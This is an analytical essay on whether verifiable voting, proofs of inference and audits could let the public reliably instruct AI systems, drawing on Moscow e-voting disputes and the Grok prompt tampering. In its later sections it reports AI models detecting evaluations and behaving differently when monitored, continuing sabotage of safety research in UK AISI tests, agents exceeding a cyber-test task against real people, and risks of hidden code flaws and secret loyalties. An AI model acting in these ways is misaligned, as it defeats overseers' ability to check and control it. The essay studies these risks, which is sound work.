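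The last row shows why this falls short of proof. Mobilisation and the opposition's boycott would produce the same shares as theft if they balanced. But they would have to balance in district after district, and loyal areas would probably differ from opposition ones. The strongest evidence against theft comes from outside Moscow. Murmansk, Yaroslavl and Rostov showed a similar pattern on the federal platform, which had no repeat voting. Either someone moved votes there by another method, or at least part of the pattern has an innocent cause.

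Venediktov's committee tried to answer the critics by publishing hourly graphs that included repeat votes. In District 198, the graphs showed a burst of hundreds of votes for Bryukhanova on Saturday evening that later went to other candidates, and another burst on Sunday morning. The other 14 districts had similar bursts. Mikhailova saw no reason why so many opposition voters would change their minds at the same hours, and thought it looked more like someone with administrator access reassigning votes. This seems to me the most suspicious evidence in the dispute, though Meduza notes that the bursts were too small to explain all the anomalies.

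The specialists in Buzin and colleagues' discussion disagreed about whether there had been fraud. Boris Ovchinnikov had earlier argued that ordinary differences between voters might explain part of the gap, but he was now confident that someone had used the system for fraud, and cited the repeat votes among his reasons. Dmitry Kuznetsov found no evidence of fraud but thought there was too little data to draw a conclusion either way. Andrei Buzin agreed that no one could convincingly prove fraud or its absence without full access, though he found the statistics suspicious.

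### Records that only the city has

Because the evidence is on the city's servers, outsiders can't confirm that the final vote in each chain of repeat votes was the one the voter sent. They would need the chains and the program that processed them. They also can't confirm that every online voter was a real person who had chosen to vote online. The system registered more online voters than had applied through the city's website. The rest may have applied through the federal services portal, but outsiders couldn't check, and some people arrived at polling stations to find that they were already on the online list.

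On 22 September Venediktov's committee asked a technical group to recount the online votes, although the recount would have no legal force. The next day he announced that the committee had found no trace of hacking or ballot stuffing (The Moscow Times, 2021). The Communist Party had already refused to recognise the online results (The Moscow Times, *Russian Communist Party Says Won't Recognize Moscow E-Voting Results*, 2021).

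Mikhail Lobanov, a candidate who led in the paper count but lost once the online votes were added, asked a Moscow court to obtain the storage media and have experts examine them. Rybin says the department sent a two-page reply denying any violations but no representative, and the court did not let the case proceed.

### September 2026

Electronic voting had become the normal way to vote in Moscow by the State Duma election of 18–20 September 2026. On the second day, the city's news channel, Moskva 24, reported in *В голосовании на выборах в Москве приняли участие более 2,8 млн человек* (2026) that more than 2.8 million people had voted, 2.5 million of them online or at electronic terminals. That is almost nine in ten, compared with about half in 2021, although the 2021 figure covers only online votes. By the end of voting, the city had issued 3,445,391 electronic ballots, according to Moskva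 24's *Явка на электронное голосование в столице составила около 3,5 млн человек* (2026).

This shift makes the result harder to question. In 2021 analysts could compare the online vote with a paper vote of the same size that observers had watched. When only about a tenth of voters use paper, they are probably an unusual group, so a gap between their choices and everyone else's is weak evidence that the online count is wrong.

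On the first day, many terminals broke down and online voters had to wait in virtual queues. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma elections begin with record online turnout* (2026) reports that some Muscovites who asked for a paper ballot didn't get one. The city's election commission blamed the queues on attacks and denied that pressure on people to vote had caused them. According to RIA Novosti's *Глава Мосгоризбиркома назвала возможную причину сбоя в системе ДЭГ* (2026), the commission's head spoke more cautiously the next day, telling the state news agency that the failure might have been connected with hacking.

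By Sunday Vadim Kovalev, the new head of the observation committee, was saying that the system had repelled massive attacks without delays or queues. *Moscow's voting system under massive cyberattacks* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported his remarks and a claim by Ella Pamfilova, who chairs Russia's Central Election Commission, that election infrastructure nationwide had faced more than 1,000 cycles of attacks. Attacks are plausible, but a voter in a queue can't tell an overloaded server from one under attack, and only the operator has the logs.

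State television announced at 21:12 on the last evening that the electronic count was complete, so the long wait of 2021 was not repeated (Vesti, *В Москве завершился подсчет электронного голосования на выборах в Госдуму*, 2026). A faster count removes one cause of suspicion but is no easier to check. Meduza reports that polling stations turned away a nationwide total of nearly 1,300 observers from the Communists and the liberal party Yabloko.

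This was also the first federal election to use GAS Vybory 2.0, the Central Election Commission's new internal system. It is separate from Moscow's voting platform, although in 2021 officials entered Moscow's online totals into the commission's previous system by hand. Pamfilova had told President Putin that the new system was fully centralised and out of the enemy's reach. Shortly before the vote, hackers breached its developer and gave journalists nearly 200 gigabytes of documents, correspondence and recorded calls.

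*Russia's Digital Elections System Creation and Vulnerabilities Disclosed* (Feoktistov and Savina, 2026) uses the leak to describe a system that had cost at least 20.5 billion roubles and largely reproduced the old one. Yevgeny Kolyushin, a Communist member of the commission, had asked how the system would prevent fraud and make voter lists and electronic votes transparent, but his colleagues ignored him and approved the plan. The breach shows that the developer was vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a vote.

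### A ledger with one owner

Moscow's blockchain was a bulletin board that belonged to one of the parties under suspicion. A chain of hashes shows that the blocks are consistent with one another. But an operator that runs all the computers storing the chain can change a vote, recalculate every later hash and update every copy, which makes the blocks consistent again. Only an outsider who kept an earlier copy, or at least an earlier hash, can detect the change. Russian Election Monitor makes the same point about the 2021 system, in which one operator controlled all the computers.

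A blockchain needs safeguards like the journalists' copy in 2019, which existed only because they acted before the city cut access. But Zhizhin had a copy in 2021 and still couldn't recount the votes, because he lacked the rules and the program for discarding repeat votes. A company that recorded people's instructions to its AI on its own servers could leave outsiders in the same position. The public chain could be flawless while the AI acted on a different list of instructions.

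Observers also have to be present when something goes wrong and free to report it, and then someone with authority has to act. A local election in Vlasikha, a town near Moscow, shows how much depends on this last condition, even with paper ballots. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2024) examines this election, in which observers recorded the order in which ballots came out of the box. At one polling station, 126 ballots from a bag that Podlazov and Makarov say officials had swapped contained no votes for a popular Communist candidate. They estimate the probability of such a sequence arising by chance at about 2 in 10 billion billion.

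They also had photographs of the security bags. The trial court refused to hear witnesses and found no evidence of significant irregularities. The appeal court ruled the statistics and photographs inadmissible. Estonia's Supreme Court, by contrast, stopped phone voting without any evidence of tampering.

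## From a verified result to what the AI receives and does

Suppose a referendum asks whether an AI that handles public money must get a person's approval before it makes any payment over $10,000. Yes wins, the proofs are valid, and an audit of paper ballots supports the result. Somebody still has to write the result up as an instruction and deliver it to the AI, either as text that it reads before each task or through training. The AI then has to interpret the instruction and act on it. For example, it has to decide whether it needs approval to pay two $6,000 bills that a supplier sends on the same day. Tampering or error at any of these steps could keep the AI from following the result, even if the count was correct.

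| Link | What outsiders could check today | How |
|---|---|---|
| Result to written instruction | Whether the instruction is the text people voted on | Put the exact text on the ballot and compare |
| Delivery by prompt | Whether a known model read that text and gave a particular reply | Hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof |
| Delivery by training | Very little for large models | Proofs of training, so far for small models |
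| Interpretation | How the model applies the text to sample cases | Publish its answers |
| Conduct | How often it breaks a clear rule | Draw recorded decisions at random |

### Public input that nobody can recount

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions. They could vote on existing rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the organisers then trained a new model on the resulting rules.

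Anyone can read the rules this process produced. But Polis issues no receipts or proofs, so participants had no independent evidence that the organisers had counted their votes. No one outside the project could confirm that the new model was trained on those rules and no others, either.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise that OpenAI ran that year with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI's researchers, with help from AI models, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec.

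OpenAI published the participants' answers, so a participant who remembers what she wrote could probably find it. Checking whether OpenAI used her answers is harder. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy and product plans, then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. It used no fixed rule to turn rankings into changes, so outsiders can't recalculate the outcome, much like the programmer in Moscow who had the whole database but not the rules for counting it. OpenAI also acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

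OpenAI presented the project as early research and never called it a vote, so it didn't break any promise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but for now the company is free to reject it.

This link is the easiest to repair. If the ballot contains the exact text of the instruction, nobody has to translate the result into words afterwards. Swiss voters already decide on exact wording when a citizens' initiative proposes a constitutional amendment. Officials could publish a hash of the text before the vote, and anyone could later compare it with the hash of the instruction that the operator says the AI is using. The drawback is that voters can only accept or reject what somebody else drafted.

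### Delivery by prompt

Companies usually give a chatbot its standing instructions in a *system prompt*, a text that the model reads before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around the company's review process. Three months earlier, Grok had briefly censored some sources, and xAI had blamed another unauthorised change.

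xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This was more than some competitors did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their most advanced models.

In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison couldn't find that line in the prompt history xAI had published on GitHub. The omission may have been careless, because xAI copied its prompts there by hand, and Willison suggested automating the process. Still, the published prompts differed from what Grok was running on, and the public learned this only because xAI quoted the missing line.

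A *transparency log* would make it harder to rewrite the published record. The company would add a hash of each new prompt to a public list before using it, and independent witnesses would sign every entry. But the log would only show what the company had published, and the company could still run a different prompt. Estonia's Supreme Court stopped phone voting over a similar gap, because nobody could fully check that the app stores would deliver the program the state had approved.

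*Hardware attestation* can narrow this gap. A special chip computes a hash of the loaded program and files, including the system prompt if the operator sets it up that way, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A user's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the public log. If Grok's prompt had been included in such a hash, altering it at 3:15 in the morning would have caused a mismatch.

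Attestation needs far less computing than a cryptographic proof of the whole calculation, but users have to trust the chip's maker. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that they depend on the maker's master keys, its internal software and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical traces such as power use. The maker's role is like that of a sole trustee in an election. Song also notes that the method works only on particular graphics chips, and not on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

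### Proving which model answered

A *proof of inference* removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. For each reply, the provider then proves that those weights produced it from the given prompt. Users have no such assurance today. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a middleman could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text on its way to the user, and no one could reliably tell from the reply.

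Until recently these proofs were too slow to be useful. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic and its academic partners built one of them, FlashProve (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system and compares it with FlashProve.

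| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Extra computing | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

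The figures for extra computing aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against a different baseline. Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving a million requests would cost $64,000, and proving only the thousand most important would cost $64. If a public instruction governed only important decisions, the operator could probably afford to prove all of them, at least with a model of this size.

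A proof's coverage matters as much as the resources it takes to produce. By default, FlashProve checks only the most likely next token after a given stretch of text. It has an optional check for whole replies, but with a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone cut short. If the AI wrote "Make the payment, but only once a person has approved it", a version that ended after "payment" would pass. Sable proves every token and the point where the reply ends. However, each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. This rules Sable out for companies that keep their models secret.

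Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because the arithmetic that companies normally use gives slightly different results depending on the hardware and the workload. Using whole numbers changes the model's predictions. Solberg found that the two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The whole-number version scored only about one point lower on standard tests, but the operator has to serve that version for the proof to apply to the model people use.

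A proof about a protocol also doesn't guarantee that the program matches it. FlashProve's designers proved their protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Switzerland's sVote failed partly because of a gap between the mathematics and the program.

Song's design avoids the whole-number model by checking random pieces of the normal calculation and allowing for rounding. It commits the provider to the weights, the sampling rule and the hidden system prompt, so even a small secret change to the prompt would be caught. The chance of catching other errors follows the same formula as voters' challenges to their devices. If half of the calculation is wrong, one random check misses this with probability ½, and seven checks all miss it less than 1% of the time. But Song uses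 105 checks in each of three categories, because the provider picks the pieces by hashing and could retry in private until the selection missed the errors. With 105 checks, the provider would almost certainly fail even after $2^{64}$ attempts.

Because the proof checks only a sample, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass under the default settings. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song chose the default settings to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which would make most of the calculation wrong. But someone could reverse a decision by changing one word, such as "approve" to "reject". Song explicitly excludes such small changes, so an instruction channel would need full proofs for any reply that matters.

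### Delivery by training

People can read and log an instruction in a prompt, and include it in a proof. If the company instead trains the AI on the instruction, the training changes the model's weights, and nobody can read the instruction there afterwards. Outsiders would then need evidence that the company used the approved text and that nothing else in the training data worked against it. Proof that the data included the text wouldn't be enough, just as a voter who finds her own ballot on the bulletin board can't rule out thousands of forged ones.

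*Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* says that a useful proof of training should, without revealing trade secrets, show that the company followed the procedure it had committed to and support claims about how much computing it used and how it filtered the data. The proof should also add less than 10% to the cost of training, because large models are already so expensive that companies would not accept doubling the cost. Earlier systems covered only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

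The newer *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also stops at 13 billion parameters. Committing to a model's weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. The proof for a 512-token challenge then takes 130.6 seconds for the largest model and 15.7 seconds for one with 125 million parameters. Proving time grows much more slowly than model size, which is promising, but the model that FlashProve handles is about 30 times as large.

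For now, an instruction that the public is supposed to check is therefore better put in a prompt than trained into the model. Training still matters because it determines how faithfully the model follows its prompt.

### What the text means to the model

A proof of inference can show that a known model produced a particular reply from the approved text, but not that the reply followed the text's instructions. The proof would be equally valid whether the AI paid both $6,000 bills without asking anyone or stopped to ask first.

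Voters could close that loophole with a longer rule, but every rule leaves some cases open. OpenAI's Spec, for example, says that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. In its 2025 project, OpenAI found that this sentence could reasonably lead to different rankings of the same answers, and that the ranking also depended on which AI model interpreted it. OpenAI called the Spec "inherently underspecified".

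The Spec has since moved further from detailed rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. This may well improve behaviour, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, because anyone can check whether a $12,000 payment had an approval, while people can disagree about whether an action was faithful to intent.

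Research gives mixed evidence about how much training on a text affects an AI's behaviour in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

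Explanations carried over better than drilling, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to instruct an AI through a written text. But someone who saw only the test scores would have thought the drilled model just as well instructed. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account of what often happens is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over.

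As a partial check before a vote, the operator could publish the model's answers to a few hundred sample cases, including the two bills for $6,000, with proofs that the committed model produced them. Voters would then know how this model interprets the text in those cases. They would need new answers whenever the operator changed the model, and they still wouldn't know how it would act in a case nobody had thought of.

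### Could auditors sample an AI's decisions?

Auditors would have to look at what the AI actually does, and they could borrow the arithmetic of ballot audits. Suppose they draw 3,000 decisions at random and find no breach of the instruction. If the AI broke the rule in 0.1% of its decisions, the chance of such a clean sample would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05,$$

so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

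A ballot audit only has to confirm the winner, so it can tolerate many errors when the lead is clear, but an audit of an AI's conduct has no such margin. Even with a breach rate of at most 0.1%, an AI that made a million payments a day could break the rule 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, auditors would have to read about 3 million decisions without finding a breach. At two minutes each, about what a ballot takes in Colorado, this would take 100,000 hours.

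To check a sample of the AI's decisions, auditors would also need a complete list of them, fixed before the draw, and a record that the AI and its operator couldn't alter, which would serve the purpose of paper ballots. The payment rule is a good candidate for this kind of audit because banks keep their own records of every payment, and an approval can carry a person's digital signature. Auditors could therefore settle most cases without argument.

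With vaguer instructions, auditors would lack an agreed correct answer. In OpenAI's project, people disagreed with the AI's reading of the Spec about 20% of the time, although OpenAI had chosen prompts on which opinions differ. At that rate, reviewers would object to about 600 decisions in a sample of 3,000, and nobody could tell how many were breaches rather than differences of opinion.

Reviewers will miss some breaches too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating by AI models during tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had found to estimate how many the monitor missed. UK AISI still treats its results as a lower limit because the monitor may miss some cheating. If reviewers recognise only half of breaches, a clean sample of 3,000 supports an upper limit of 0.2% instead of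 0.1%. If they can't recognise a certain kind of breach, a sample of any size provides no evidence about how often it occurs.

A model may also act differently if it recognises a test, whereas paper ballots stay the same when auditors draw them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, placed in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulations from real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports a later test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, as the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) notes.

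Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that a model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines the evidence the test provides, and that the problem becomes harder to detect as models get better at concealing it. Such suspicion doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

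Auditors can avoid much of this problem by sampling real decisions instead of staging tests. The AI would act first, the operator would commit to the day's records, and only then would the auditors choose a random sample to read. The AI couldn't predict which decisions they would choose, just as a voting machine can't predict which voter will challenge it. People would have to accept that strangers might read their dealings with the AI. The AI could also still limit its breaches to cases where reviewers were unlikely to recognise them.

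Even an honest sample represents only the kinds of situation it came from. In one round of UK AISI tests, no model sabotaged research unprompted. When testers started the models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3%. Auditors who sampled only ordinary days would have reported a rate near zero for both models. If situations like these came up once a year, a random sample would hardly ever include one.

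A single rare act may also matter more than all the others. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone well beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that this happened in a small number of runs. In response, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor the tests as they ran. If auditors read a random 1% of an AI's decisions and one decision is catastrophic, they have a 99% chance of missing it.

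Auditors could read every decision above a certain level of importance and sample the rest, though somebody other than the AI would have to judge how important each one was. Finding a catastrophic act would not undo it, whereas a full hand count can replace a wrong election result. An AI's decisions could have something like a risk limit only if people checked the most consequential ones before the AI acted on them.

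## Which guarantees survive when the AI is more capable than its checkers

People who approve an AI's most important decisions in advance are in charge only if their approval really controls what it does. The claim that a verifiable channel keeps humanity in charge rests on seven premises:

1. The right people took part.
2. The question and the options were fair.
3. The record shows what each voter meant to choose.
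4. The count is right.
5. The AI received that result.
6. The AI understood it.
7. The AI acts on it.

Voting methods give strong evidence that votes were recorded and counted correctly. They can also show that only people on the voter list took part, and attestation can partly show what the AI received. Voting methods help little in checking whether the question was fair, and not at all in checking whether the AI understood or obeyed the instruction. If the seven premises were independent and each 95% likely, the chance that all of them held would be $0.95^7$, or about 70%. Making the count certain would raise this only to about 74%.

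### Who votes, and on what

Even a perfect eligibility check only compares ballots with a list. No world register of adults exists, and a government compiling its own country's part could invent citizens or leave out opponents. Inspectors could pick names at random and visit those people. If 2% of the names were invented, a sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. A government that pads its list may also keep inspectors out, but its refusal would at least be public, and the rules could exclude lists that nobody had inspected.

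Somebody also has to decide who belongs on the list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that the programmers of a powerful AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But he concedes that how they consult humanity will affect the outcome, because they are still making a decision when they hand one to humanity.

Whoever sets the agenda may be able to pick the winner without altering or miscounting any ballots. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If the first vote is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

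If voters rank all the options on one ballot, any cycle in majority preferences becomes visible, and a rule fixed in advance can resolve it. Letting citizens add options also limits what an agenda-setter can leave out. These remedies are partial because an AI that could predict millions of people's rankings would find opportunities to manipulate the agenda much faster than people could close them.

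### Persuasion before the vote

A hand-marked ballot records a voter's choice, however she came to make it. An AI that talked privately with a billion people could change minds before the vote, and the ballots would accurately record the choices it had caused. To turn a tie into a 52–48 win, it would only have to persuade one voter in fifty to switch sides.

Banning all persuasion would go too far, since voters may badly need what the AI knows. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where it is could tell Fred, open both boxes to let him look, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Opening the boxes is the best model for an AI that advises voters, because Fred can see for himself. The AI could publish evidence that anyone can examine, and say nothing about the vote in private conversations.

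People could partly test whether private persuasion was affecting the result. Suppose the AI had to avoid discussing the vote with a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Pollsters could then ask 10,000 users from that group and 10,000 others how they planned to vote. If the AI had no effect, a gap of two percentage points or more between the groups would appear less than 1% of the time. The test would understate the effect if users passed the AI's arguments on to friends. It also couldn't show whether the AI had informed people or manipulated them.

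### If the AI could compute discrete logarithms

Much of the cryptography behind the count, which looks like the safest premise, relies on nobody being able to compute discrete logarithms with full-size numbers. If an AI could, it would be able to work out the toy referendum's secret key, 3, from the public key and then read every ballot, including those on old boards.

The AI could also calculate voters' signing keys, if their signatures rest on the same problem, and cast ballots in the names of people who didn't vote. It could forge shuffle proofs like those in Switzerland's 2019 system. The remedy for that system, deriving the commitment parameters from a public hash, wouldn't help, because this AI could still calculate how the parameters are related.

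The proof of correct decryption would stay sound however much computing power the AI had, because proving a false total would require an exponent that doesn't exist. For the same reason, nobody could prove that a ballot with five votes holds a 0 or a 1. The AI could add valid ballots to the board, but it couldn't prove a wrong total for the ballots there.

| Guarantee | What it rests on | If discrete logarithms become easy |
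|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a posted ballot | Discrete logarithms | Fails, even for old ballots |
| Only the voter could have signed her ballot | Discrete logarithms, in many signature schemes | Fails in those schemes |
| The servers shuffled the ballots honestly | Discrete logarithms, if the proof uses commitments like sVote's | Fails |
| Each ballot holds a 0 or a 1 | Arithmetic and a hash function | Holds |
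| Officials decrypted the total correctly | Arithmetic and a hash function | Holds |
| A sample of paper supports the winner | Probability, fair dice and intact ballots | Holds |

A less efficient shuffle proof would survive too. The server publishes its real shuffle and a decoy shuffle of the same ballots. Someone then tosses a coin in public, and depending on the result, the server reveals either how it turned the original ballots into the decoy or how the decoy can be turned into the real output. If the server changed a vote, at least one of those steps is impossible to show, so it has at most an even chance of avoiding detection. After 40 rounds with fresh decoys, that chance is below one in a trillion, however powerful the server's computer is. But the server has to shuffle every ballot 40 extra times.

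Designers can make either secrecy or correctness hold against any computer, however powerful, but not both. A powerful enough computer can work out a vote from a published number that fits only that vote, such as the encrypted ballot (16, 8). When the number fits every possible value, as the commitment in the Swiss example does, no computer can ever work out the value from it, but a powerful enough one could pass off a false value as the original.

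In an ordinary election there is a good case for giving secrecy the permanent protection, because a forger has to break the cryptography before the result is final, whereas a snoop can wait for decades. This argument is weaker if the AI is more capable than its checkers on the day of the vote, because it might forge the result in time. Correctness should then get the permanent protection, and voters should assume that the AI will one day know how each of them voted. That knowledge would make it possible to threaten or reward voters on a larger scale than any vote buyer has managed. Paper ballots marked in a booth avoid this dilemma, because a ballot with no identifying marks, mixed with others in a box, contains nothing to decrypt.

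The mathematics of risk-limiting audits doesn't depend on anyone's computing power. Even a superintelligence couldn't improve a gambler's odds in a fair game, and auditors can do the arithmetic on a pocket calculator. The dice, the ballot boxes and the ballot manifest are physical, and an AI with robots or human accomplices could tamper with them. But swapping millions of ballots would take many accomplices or robots in many places, where guards and rival observers may notice. By contrast, someone who has calculated a secret key can read encrypted ballots without leaving a trace.

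### What AI has already found

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that Anthropic researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but it affected no system in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main standards meant to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. An internal research version of Claude found the results. Three of the papers support the security of lattice systems, and the fourth describes a quantum attack on some of them, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

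The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the view of a panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance. The attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks take much less computation and are still far from practical.

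The new attack matters because it means that larger lattice components add much less protection than designers had believed. As a simplified example, suppose an attack takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ operations, where $n$ is the size of each component. Doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 then raises the number of operations from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. If the attack took $2^n$ operations, the same change would raise the number from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. The US standards keep $n$ at 256 and use more components for higher security, so they don't rely on larger components. The panel expects better versions of the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether these will make the standards any easier to break.

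It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which a broken scheme is easy to replace. Combining schemes works well for signatures, because if a ballot needs valid signatures from two unrelated schemes, a forger has to break both. But replacing a broken scheme doesn't keep already published ballots secret, because the new scheme can't protect old copies. Anyone can download encrypted ballots from a public bulletin board, and the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

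Combining schemes could protect ballots as well. The voter's device could split her vote into two random-looking numbers, for instance a 1 into 7 and 5, which add up to 12, or 1 modulo 11. It would encrypt the two numbers with unrelated schemes, and officials would add up the numbers under each scheme separately, then combine the two totals. A snoop who broke only one scheme would learn nothing about her vote. The device would also have to prove that the two numbers add up to 0 or 1, which is harder when they are encrypted under different schemes.

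Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed on 5 December that each had discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. These flaws are mathematical and have no connection with the lattice papers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the new post-quantum standards, but they are rushing to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

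Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but wouldn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies and the US government haven't disclosed whether the flaws weaken the affected systems or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

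Secrecy has a good reason, which is to give defenders time to switch cryptography. But a verification program will keep accepting proofs after their assumptions have failed. Soghoian understands that the people who know which cryptography is affected are sworn to secrecy. Two of the organisations that know also build the kind of AI that a public channel would instruct. Voters would have to trust them or use a method whose correctness doesn't depend on cryptography.

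### Verification software that an AI wrote

People may well ask an AI to write the program that checks the count. A capable AI could hide a flaw in it that looks like an honest mistake, as the Swiss trapdoor did. Asking the same AI to review the code would be no safeguard.

Machine-checked proofs are a good partial answer. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that the program accepts only records that meet a formal definition of a correct count. People then have to trust the checker and understand the definition, which could be far shorter than the program.

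A machine-checked proof can still rest on a wrong definition. Lean confirms that Anthropic's lattice proofs follow from their formal statements, but Martin notes that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. A machine-checked version of sVote's security proof could have contained the same false assumption as the original.

People should therefore write the definition themselves. Better still, rival groups could each write one and use the proof checker to test whether the definitions are equivalent. People could run the finished program on computers built before the AI existed, which the AI had no chance to corrupt.

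### An AI that wants to follow the public

If the count is right and the AI sincerely wants to carry out humanity's decision, it can verify the record itself, and better than any human auditor could. It could recompute every proof, compare every custody record, and refuse an instruction that didn't match the ballots.

An AI more capable than its checkers would still depend on people for its evidence. If it knew that someone could forge signatures, it would need to know what was on the paper ballots, which it would see only through scans, cameras and reports. Whoever controlled those could show it a false election, so they are the main threat in this case.

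Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. It warns that AI workforces could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

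A verifiable channel makes it harder to deceive an AI that is loyal to the public, but it does little about the dangers in Forethought's list. An AI that its makers trained to serve them will obey them without a forged vote. An AI with a secret loyalty could follow every public instruction until the people it secretly serves told it to do otherwise. Leaders with a private copy could ignore the channel, because proof that one copy received the public's instruction doesn't show that no other copy is running. Banks and laboratories could limit what a private copy did directly by refusing requests that lacked proof of coming from the approved model, but the copy could still advise its owners.

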